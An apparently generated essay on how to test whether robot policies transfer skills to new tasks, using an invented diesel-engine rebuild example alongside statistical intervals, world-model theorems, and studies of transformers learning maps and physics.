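Their overall score weights each condition by how often it would occur in real use. This makes sense for a customer but can hide a failure to transfer. Suppose 90% of requests involve nothing newer than an unfamiliar object, and the robot handles 80% of those. Its overall score is at least 72%, even if it fails every new task. Judging general skill therefore requires a separate score for each condition.

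A further experiment would hold the amount of training data fixed and vary its diversity. A company could give each of three policies 3,000 practice rebuilds, training the first on 3 engines 1,000 times each, the second on 30 engines 100 times each, and the third on 300 engines 10 times each. If success on unseen engines rises from the first policy to the third, variety must be responsible, because the amount of practice is the same, perhaps because no single memorized motion works on 300 engines.

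A less flattering explanation is that a set of 300 engines is more likely to contain one that closely resembles the test engine. Researchers therefore have to repeat the search for near-copies for each training set. Felix and Yanase expect diversity to matter more than volume, but they have a stake in the answer because they are developing a robot and a platform to collect data from many contributors. Ai2's similar experiment, with 50,000 demonstrations, found little benefit from adding environments.

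### What thirty trials can show

Tests on real robots are slow, and the resulting scores often rest on very few attempts. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of attempts, then

interval = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

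For small samples, researchers prefer it to the simpler textbook formula, partly because that formula gives an interval of zero width when a robot never succeeds. Here are the intervals for Tang and colleagues' real-robot tests.

| Version of the model | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 of 30 | 0% | 0–11% |
| Trained on LIBERO only | 7 of 30 | 23% | 12–41% |
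| Final model | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42–75% |

The intervals don't quite overlap, so the order of the three versions is fairly secure, but their exact success rates are uncertain. The final model might fail more often than it succeeds, and the base model's real success rate might be one in ten.

Even these intervals are somewhat optimistic, because they treat the 30 attempts as independent. Tang and colleagues tried each of ten objects and five block layouts twice. If the second attempt always had the same result as the first, there would effectively be only 15 attempts, and the final model's interval would widen to 36–80%. But the final model's two attempts matched in 7 of the 15 pairs, about as often as independent attempts would, so the narrower interval is probably closer to the truth for those objects.

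The bigger problem is that only ten objects were tested. The version trained only on LIBERO made six successful pickups across four objects, with two each for the rope and the screw and one each for a remote control and a tennis ball. None of the three versions picked up the air pump or the brush. A hundred more attempts with the same ten objects would give a precise success rate for those objects but almost no information about success with others.

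Simulated tests have the same weakness, even with more attempts. LIBERO has 40 tasks, and Tang and colleagues ran each one 50 times. The margin of error on those 2,000 attempts is about 2 points, but it doesn't account for how the score might change with a different choice of tasks. Zhou and colleagues also ran each LIBERO-Pro task 50 times, while *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) used 20 attempts per task, or 200 for each kind of change in each group of ten tasks. At 200 attempts, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

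With a fixed number of attempts, researchers usually learn more by trying many tasks once than a few tasks many times. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) took this approach, comparing new policies with baseline versions on one attempt at each of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so neither could benefit from an easier set. For one pair of policies, in the tests with changed cameras, the new policy succeeded on 71 tasks that the baseline failed, and the baseline succeeded on 9 that the new policy failed. Two equally good policies would have split those 80 tasks about evenly, so luck can't explain the result. For another pair the split was 31 to 28, which is no evidence of a difference.

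### The engine test with invented figures

An engine test could combine these methods as follows. All the figures are invented.

1. Engineers finish the simulator and list every engine it can produce. Someone outside the team then chooses a V6 diesel and searches the training data for near-copies.
2. The engineers make four copies of one base model and leave the first as it is. They train the second on simulated petrol engines and the third for just as long on unrelated simulated work, such as folding laundry with the same arms. The fourth, a specialist, practises on the real diesel.
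3. They stop all training and give each copy the same tools, work order and time limit.
4. Each copy attempts to rebuild the real diesel many times. An attempt succeeds if the engine then runs for an hour without leaking.
5. The copy trained on petrol engines also attempts the petrol engine in simulation and in the workshop, and the diesel in simulation.

| Copy | Success on the real diesel |
|---|---|
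| Base model | 5% |
| Trained on unrelated work | 20% |
| Trained on petrol engines | 35% |
| Specialist trained on the diesel | 80% |

The normalized transfer score compares the improvement from training on other engines with the improvement from training on the diesel itself:

normalized transfer = (engine-trained − base) / (specialist − base) = (35 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 30/75 = 0.40

Practice on simulated petrol engines has therefore given the robot 40% of the benefit it would get from training directly on the diesel. This calculation is close to Hammerton's formula for trainees who have just finished simulator training, but it uses success rates instead of error scores.

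The copy trained on laundry serves the same purpose as the active control group in the chess studies. It reached 20% without any engine practice, so only 15 of the 30 points, or 0.20 on the normalized scale, come from practice on engines. A company that compared its robot only with the base model would overstate the benefit of its engine simulator by a factor of two.

The normalized score can also rise because the engineers trained the specialist carelessly. If the specialist reached only 50%, the score would be 30/45, or 0.67, although the engine-trained robot was no better. When the specialist is hardly better than the base model, the score becomes meaningless. Readers need the raw success rates to spot either problem.

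The 15-point difference between the laundry copy and the engine copy would also be hard to establish. With 30 rebuilds each, the difference would have a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be luck. Each copy would need about 140 rebuilds to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size at the usual 5% significance level, and few workshops could afford that many. Scoring each step of a rebuild would provide more data, but a badly seated bolt can spoil every later step, so 50 steps on one engine provide much less information than 50 independent attempts.

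The remaining results fill in the four cells from the beginning of the report.

| | In the simulator | In the real workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Four-cylinder petrol engine (trained) | 90% | 70% |
| V6 diesel (new) | 60% | 35% |

Moving to the workshop leaves the robot with 70/90, or 78%, of its success on the petrol engine. Changing to the diesel leaves it with 60/90, or 67%, of its success in the simulator. If the two changes acted independently, each would remove the same share of successes whether or not the other was present, so the expected result on the real diesel would be

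90% × (70/90) × (60/90) ≈ 47%

The robot succeeded only 35% of the time on the diesel engine in the real workshop, so the two gaps compound. Between simulation and the real workshop, it keeps 78% of its success rate on the petrol engine but only 58% (35/60) on the diesel.

Fei and colleagues found the same pattern when they made two changes at once to LIBERO tasks. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, such as a new camera position with a new starting pose, over 2,000 attempts. Their measure is a covariance calculated among the successful attempts, and it is negative exactly when

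success with both changes × success with neither < success with the first × success with the second

For the engines, 35 × 90 is 3,150 and 70 × 60 is 4,200, so the gap is negative here too. Fei and colleagues consistently found negative gaps, meaning that success with both changes was lower than the separate results predicted. They made all of their changes in one simulator, so their results don't show that a reality gap and a task gap must compound, but they make it risky to estimate the result on a real diesel from the other three cells.

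The engineers would again need enough attempts to tell 35% from 47%. With thirty rebuilds, the interval around 35% would be about 21–53%, which includes 47%. A hundred would narrow it to 26–45%, which excludes 47%, but the rates in the other three cells are also uncertain.

The test still needs a check for shortcuts. The engineers could leave the diesel in place and change the work order from a full rebuild to a new fuel pump. They could also put the petrol engine back on the stand and ask for a job the robot had never practised on that engine. In each case they would count how often the robot starts the old job anyway, as π0.5 tended to do in LIBERO's scenes.

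### What a report must disclose

Anyone who claims that a robot's success on a new real-world task shows a general skill should publish the following:

- **Training tasks:** every task the system practised, the variations its simulator could generate, and the amount of practice.
- **Earlier exposure:** what the developers know about the base model's data, how they searched for near-copies of the test task, and the closest matches they found.
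- **Choice of test:** who chose the test tasks and when, and whether anyone adjusted the training, prompt or software after seeing results on them.
- **Help during the test:** any manual, demonstration, coaching, memory of earlier attempts or object-finding software.
- **All four cells:** results for trained and new tasks, in simulation and in reality, with the same rule for success.
- **Comparisons:** scores for the base model, a copy trained on unrelated work and a specialist trained on the test task.
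- **Shortcut checks:** results with changed instructions and moved parts, including how often the robot carried out the old task.
- **Counts:** successes and attempts for each task and object, with intervals, and the number of different tasks and objects.
- **Discarded attempts:** every attempt that someone stopped or left out, and the reason.
- **Side effects:** damage, wrong parts handled, and each time a person stepped in.

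## Whether transfer shows an understanding of the world

Suppose a company publishes everything on this list, and its robot passes the shortcut checks and rebuilds several types of engine it has never practised on. That would be good evidence of a reusable skill. Some people would go further and conclude that the robot has a world model, because they can't see how else it could cope with so many new situations.

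Their argument starts from the number of possible rebuilds. Suppose a rebuild takes 50 steps, and at each step the robot may find any of ten situations, such as a seized bolt or a missing washer. There are then 10⁵⁰ possible rebuilds, far too many for a robot to practise or a computer to store. A robot that nearly always succeeds therefore can't be relying on a memorized list of rebuilds. It must work out what to do from something much smaller, such as knowledge of how the parts behave.

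But a short list of memorized responses might also be enough. If the right response depends only on the current step and situation, 500 responses (50 steps × 10 situations) cover all 10⁵⁰ rebuilds, and the robot never has to predict anything. The argument is convincing only for tasks in which the right action depends on what will happen several steps later.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

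Researchers have turned this argument into a theorem, which requires an exact definition of a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, published in October 2026, criticizes the use of the term for everything from learned simulators to video generators. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define it narrowly as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another.

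Their agent receives a goal made up of sub-goals that it must reach in order, and *n* is the largest number of sub-goals it can handle. It also has a failure rate, δ. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If *p* is the true probability of some transition, then anyone who can observe the agent's choices for enough different goals can calculate an estimate, *p̂*, such that

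|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table gives the largest possible error when *p* is 0.5.

| Sub-goals (*n*) | δ = 0 | δ = 50% | δ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The estimate improves as the agent becomes more competent or its goals become longer. An agent that achieves goals with a thousand sub-goals even a tenth as often as the best possible agent must encode fairly accurate information about its world.

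A researcher can extract the estimate by giving the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose a worn socket grips a bolt on 70% of attempts. The researcher tells the robot to make 100 attempts and lets it aim for either "at most *k* grips" or "more than *k* grips". Each option starts with a different movement, so the robot's first movement reveals its choice. As *k* increases, a perfect agent chooses "more than *k*" until *k* reaches 70 and then switches, from which the researcher can infer that the probability is about 0.7. A less competent agent may choose wrongly when the two options are almost equally likely, so its switching point gives a rougher estimate.

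The agent can miss rare events entirely. If the socket slips on 1% of attempts, the error bound for a perfect agent with 101 sub-goals is 0.014. That is larger than the 0.01 probability of a slip, so the agent could behave as though the socket never slips.

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only immediate goals need no world model. They construct a policy that is optimal for one-step goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could work out the probabilities from its choices. An agent that never has to look ahead could therefore use something like the list of 500 responses.

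A test of the method used simulated agents in a small random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The method's estimates were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

### What thirty rebuilds leave unproved

The theorem covers every kind of agent, including one that uses an enormous list of correct responses. Such a list would contain the transition probabilities in the sense that a researcher could calculate them from it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a capable agent predicts anything. Richens and colleagues state that it proves only that the policy contains the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

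A test on a real diesel engine also falls far short of the theorem's conditions. Thirty successful rebuilds from one work order show competence at one goal, however many steps it takes. The proof requires success at a suitable set of either-or goals, though not at every possible goal, and a robot that follows a fixed work order never faces those choices.

The workshop doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions either. The proof assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely and in which it can get from any state to any other. A mechanic can't see a crack inside a cylinder head and can't undo it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything, and to less general agents. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points to another assumption, that somebody tells the agent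 which task or environment it faces. The paper examines what an agent must hold in memory if it has to find this out itself.

Engineers could bring the engine test closer to the theorem by letting the robot choose between repairing a damaged part and replacing it, and by varying how likely each is to work. Suppose the robot rebuilt twenty unfamiliar engines but did no better than chance at choosing a promising repair over a hopeless one. Anyone who had inferred from the rebuilds that it had a world model should then withdraw that inference.

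### Causes and correlations

An earlier theorem concerns changes in the environment rather than in the goal. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. When the agent's decisions fall only slightly short of the best possible ones, the error in that model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

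For example, worn piston rings let oil onto a spark plug. An inspector who has learned only that oily plugs and worn rings go together will pass a bad engine after someone has wiped the plug, but one who knows that the wear causes the oil won't take a wiped plug as a sign of good rings.

The extraction again depends on finding where a decision switches. Suppose the inspector earns one point for passing an engine that runs, nothing for passing one that doesn't, and half a point for sending any engine back. Someone fits new rings to a known share of the engines, which ensures that those engines run, but the inspector can't tell which engines have them. If a perfect inspector starts passing engines when the share reaches 3/8, half of the engines must run at that point. If *q* is the chance that an engine with old rings runs, then 3/8 + (5/8)*q* = 1/2, so *q* is 1/5.

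Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This is reasonable for an inspector who only gives a verdict on an engine, but it excludes a robot that is rebuilding one. They also assume that the agent knows what has changed.

Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent can pursue any goal in a fixed world by knowing what follows each action, even if it can't tell which of two things that change together causes the other. The theorem about new environments requires success across a large set of changes, and moving from a simulator to one workshop is a single change, so the result doesn't show that crossing the reality gap is better evidence of causal knowledge than crossing the task gap.

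### Good directions from a bad map

The theorems concern agents that succeed across a very wide range of goals or conditions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, examined what a model had learned when its success was impressive but narrower. They trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Given a start and a destination, each model learned to predict the next turn.

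Some models learned from shortest routes, some from nearly shortest routes and others from random wandering. All gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips. The model trained on shortest routes gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

Valid moves alone can be weak evidence of understanding. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

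They therefore added a test of consistency. If two rides to the same destination reach the same corner by different routes, the same onward directions are valid for both, so a model with an accurate map should accept the same directions in each case. They also forced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

| Training routes | Valid trips, no detours | Consistency test | Valid trips, 75% of turns replaced |
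|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 10% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 96% | 5% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 51% |

Replacing just 1% of turns reduced the share of valid trips from the shortest-route model to 66%. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct directions with random mistakes added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

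In *How smart is machine intelligence?*, Brodsky quotes one of the researchers, Ashesh Rambachan, on why such models mislead people. Rambachan finds it hard to imagine a person who can get around New York without understanding its map. Successful navigation is much weaker evidence of understanding in a model that has practised on millions of examples.

The study also tested language models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues fully determined who sat where, but scored only 21% on recognising that different clues had left the same possibilities open. That result is too old to settle whether current models have the same weakness. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much newer models have improved at unfamiliar games, but it doesn't measure this kind of consistency.

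### The map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-route model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's location from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also use it to work out which intersection came next for 89% of the moves they tested.

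A model's internal activity can contain a map that the model doesn't use, so Beckmann and colleagues changed the internal signal for the taxi's location and checked whether the model's next turn suited the new location. It did in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted the signal for a random intersection.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model had a good map but gave bad directions because it lost track of the taxi's location. The signals for different intersections overlap, and the correct one weakens when the taxi has made many moves but is still far from its destination, a situation that was rare in training but common in the tests. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct location, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in their detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

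This explanation doesn't hold for the other models. By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% of intersections from the shortest-route model and 17% from the nearly-shortest-route model. Both models had learned the direction of the destination, but neither had an accurate street map.

The random-route model may have formed a better map partly because it trained on about 30 times as many trips as the shortest-route model. But the nearly-shortest-route model trained on about ten times as many trips as the shortest-route model, and its map was hardly better, so variety probably mattered more than quantity. A robot that learns only from expert rebuilds may be like a taxi model trained only on good routes. One that trains by trial and error also practises in the awkward situations that follow its mistakes.

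The consistency test would be easy to adapt for engines. Two people could take apart identical diesels in different orders until both were in the same half-dismantled state, and the robot should then accept the same next steps for each. A second test would be to refit a part while the robot was working. Vafa and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that a successful rebuild reflects a coherent picture of the engine, but consistently passing both tests would largely remove that doubt. If the robot failed, Beckmann and colleagues' results are a reason to examine the policy's internals before concluding that it has no such picture.

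### Predicting orbits without gravity

A coherent map still doesn't explain why anything happens. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that could predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

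They trained it on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. A model that had already learned the law should need few examples.

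The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and it found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas didn't include distance. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, distances and speeds, the same procedure recovered Newton's law, so the task was feasible.

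The researchers found something similar in models trained on the board game Othello. When a model reconstructed the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the reconstructed board still implied the right set of legal moves. The model had kept enough information to choose a next move but lost some of the rest. An engine policy could likewise track which bolt comes next without representing what the bolts are for.

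*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it never learned an accurate map of space, and without one it could hardly calculate distances. They trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise to make the predictions more stable.

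The number of past positions each model received then determined what it learned. Physics needs only two, because over a short time interval Δ*t*

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

A model that receives just these two positions has to compute the acceleration, and hence the force, to make a good prediction. Liu and colleagues could read the force from such a model almost perfectly. They could read the force less accurately from a model that received 100 positions, but could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. This model had apparently fitted a curve to the orbit and continued it, much as Kepler would have done.

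Liu and colleagues' results weaken the claim that transformers can't learn physical laws from prediction, but they also undermine the idea that successful prediction shows understanding. The models that fitted curves, as Kepler did, predicted positions more accurately than those that used forces, as Newton did, because using many past positions makes a prediction less sensitive to noise. Choosing a model by accuracy alone would therefore favor Kepler's method. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model that has learned the physical law would cope with situations far outside its training.

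For the engine robot, the comparable test is a new job that depends on the same physics. After training the robot on rebuilds, engineers could give it a few examples of cylinder heads that leaked and ask it to predict which others will leak. If it learned to predict leaks much faster than a copy trained on laundry, even a sceptic persuaded by the orbit study should accept that it had learned something about pressure and sealing.

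### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet has a more basic objection to measuring intelligence by success. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce almost any level of skill by supplying enough prior knowledge or practice, even in a system that can hardly generalize. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account how hard it is to generalize to those tasks.

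Suppose a robot and an apprentice rebuild a diesel engine equally well, the robot after 100,000 simulated rebuilds and the apprentice after thirty real ones. They have the same skill, but by Chollet's definition the apprentice is probably far more intelligent. Roscoe's transfer effectiveness ratio, which divides the reduction in real practice by the hours spent in a simulator, similarly adjusts for practice but, unlike Chollet's definition, not for what the learner already knew.

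Developers' knowledge can also help a system. Mind Matters' *The Fiction of Generalizable AI* describes Chollet's distinction between situations new to the system and those new to its developers as well. A diesel engine missing from the simulator isn't new to engineers who expected it in the test, which is another reason for outsiders to choose the engine. The article also claims there has been no real progress towards generalization. Results such as those on ARC-AGI-3 make that claim hard to defend.

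Chollet's measure is hard to apply because it requires deciding how much each learner knew at the start. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) accepts his definition but points out that built-in knowledge is hard to weigh against experience. The apprentice has a body shaped by evolution and has handled objects since infancy. The robot's base model may have been trained on thousands of repair manuals. There is no agreed way to convert these into a common unit, so the comparison between thirty rebuilds and 100,000 is less clear than it looks.

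*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Learning efficiently is also different from understanding. A mechanic who took forty years to learn how engines work may understand them better than an apprentice who learns quickly.

Chollet can therefore accept that the robot has a great deal of skill, and perhaps even understanding, while denying that a successful rebuild measures its intelligence. He should be persuaded that a robot is intelligent if it mastered the diesel, and then other machines its developers had not anticipated, with about as much practice as a person needs and no large advantage in prior knowledge.

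### If competence is understanding

On a functional view, understanding is a set of abilities, whatever produces them. Someone who understands engines can rebuild them, predict what will go wrong, explain a fault and change the plan when a part is missing. On this view, a robot that could do all of this across a wide enough range of engines would understand them, and there would be no further question of whether it *really* did, because understanding consists only of those abilities.

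The view matches how people judge one another. A garage owner hires a mechanic based on their work and their answers to questions, without examining their brain. The view also makes the amount of practice irrelevant, since a robot that learned slowly would have the same abilities as one that learned quickly.

The Manhattan study is a possible objection to this view, because the taxi models performed well without an accurate map. A functionalist can reply that they performed well only on undisturbed trips, and that their collapse on detours revealed a lack of understanding without anyone having to look inside them. The theorem of Richens and colleagues offers some support for this reply, because it shows that a policy competent at a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must contain accurate information about its world.

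A functionalist has to state in advance which abilities count, because otherwise "sufficiently wide" could expand after every failure. For the engine robot, these abilities might include predicting that a cylinder head tightened from one side will leak, and working out why a rebuilt engine turns over but won't start. If the robot rebuilt the diesel but failed at both, a functionalist should say that it has a skill but doesn't understand engines.

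Evidence from inside the policy would matter less to a functionalist. Suppose a robot could do everything on the list, but researchers found only a vast collection of separate rules in its network. A functionalist would still credit it with understanding, but someone who thinks understanding requires a unified model would not. No robot can yet do everything on the list, but the disagreement affects how much effort researchers should put into looking inside policies rather than designing harder tests.

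### Language models and the physical world

Robot-use agents have made the dispute more practical. In the short essay *Robot-Use Agents* (September 2026), Phillip Isola reviews three reasons researchers have given for thinking that language models couldn't fully control robots. The first is that the models have poor spatial intelligence, a view he attributes to Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. The second, which he attributes to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is that they don't understand causes and physics well enough. The third is that they respond too slowly.

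Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks these limits are "starting to melt away" with models such as GPT-6 Astra. His claim is mainly about what the models can do with a robot. He cautions that they still perform far worse than systems built for a particular robot and that other problems remain, including slow responses.

Both sides can cite results on RoboDojo. GPT-6 Astra did far better than specialized policies on tasks for which none of them had demonstrations, which is hard to explain if language models have no useful spatial or physical knowledge. But it failed every attempt to insert tubes into a rack. That might be due to a poor understanding of contact between objects, or equally to inaccurate vision or an interface that can't control force.

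LeCun has long favoured systems with an explicit world model, and Richens and colleagues cite his 2022 proposal as one of the approaches their theorem gives reason to pursue. They reason that an agent can't become general without learning a model of its world, so engineers might as well build one in. But the theorem applies to any architecture. A language model that became competent at enough long physical tasks would also have to contain a world model, so the theorem can't show that language models are incapable of learning one.

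Engineers could use the diesel to help settle the matter by testing knowledge of physics separately from control of the arm. They could show a language model an unfamiliar injector, ask what would happen if a mechanic pushed, twisted or overtightened it, and then have a skilled person carry out each action. Consistently accurate predictions about parts that no manual describes should be strong evidence against the view that Isola attributes to LeCun. To answer the concern about spatial intelligence, the model would also have to judge from the camera images where the injector was and whether it would fit.

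Isola should be less confident if newer models keep improving on familiar tabletop tasks but make no progress on parts like these, even with better cameras, force control and as much time as they need.
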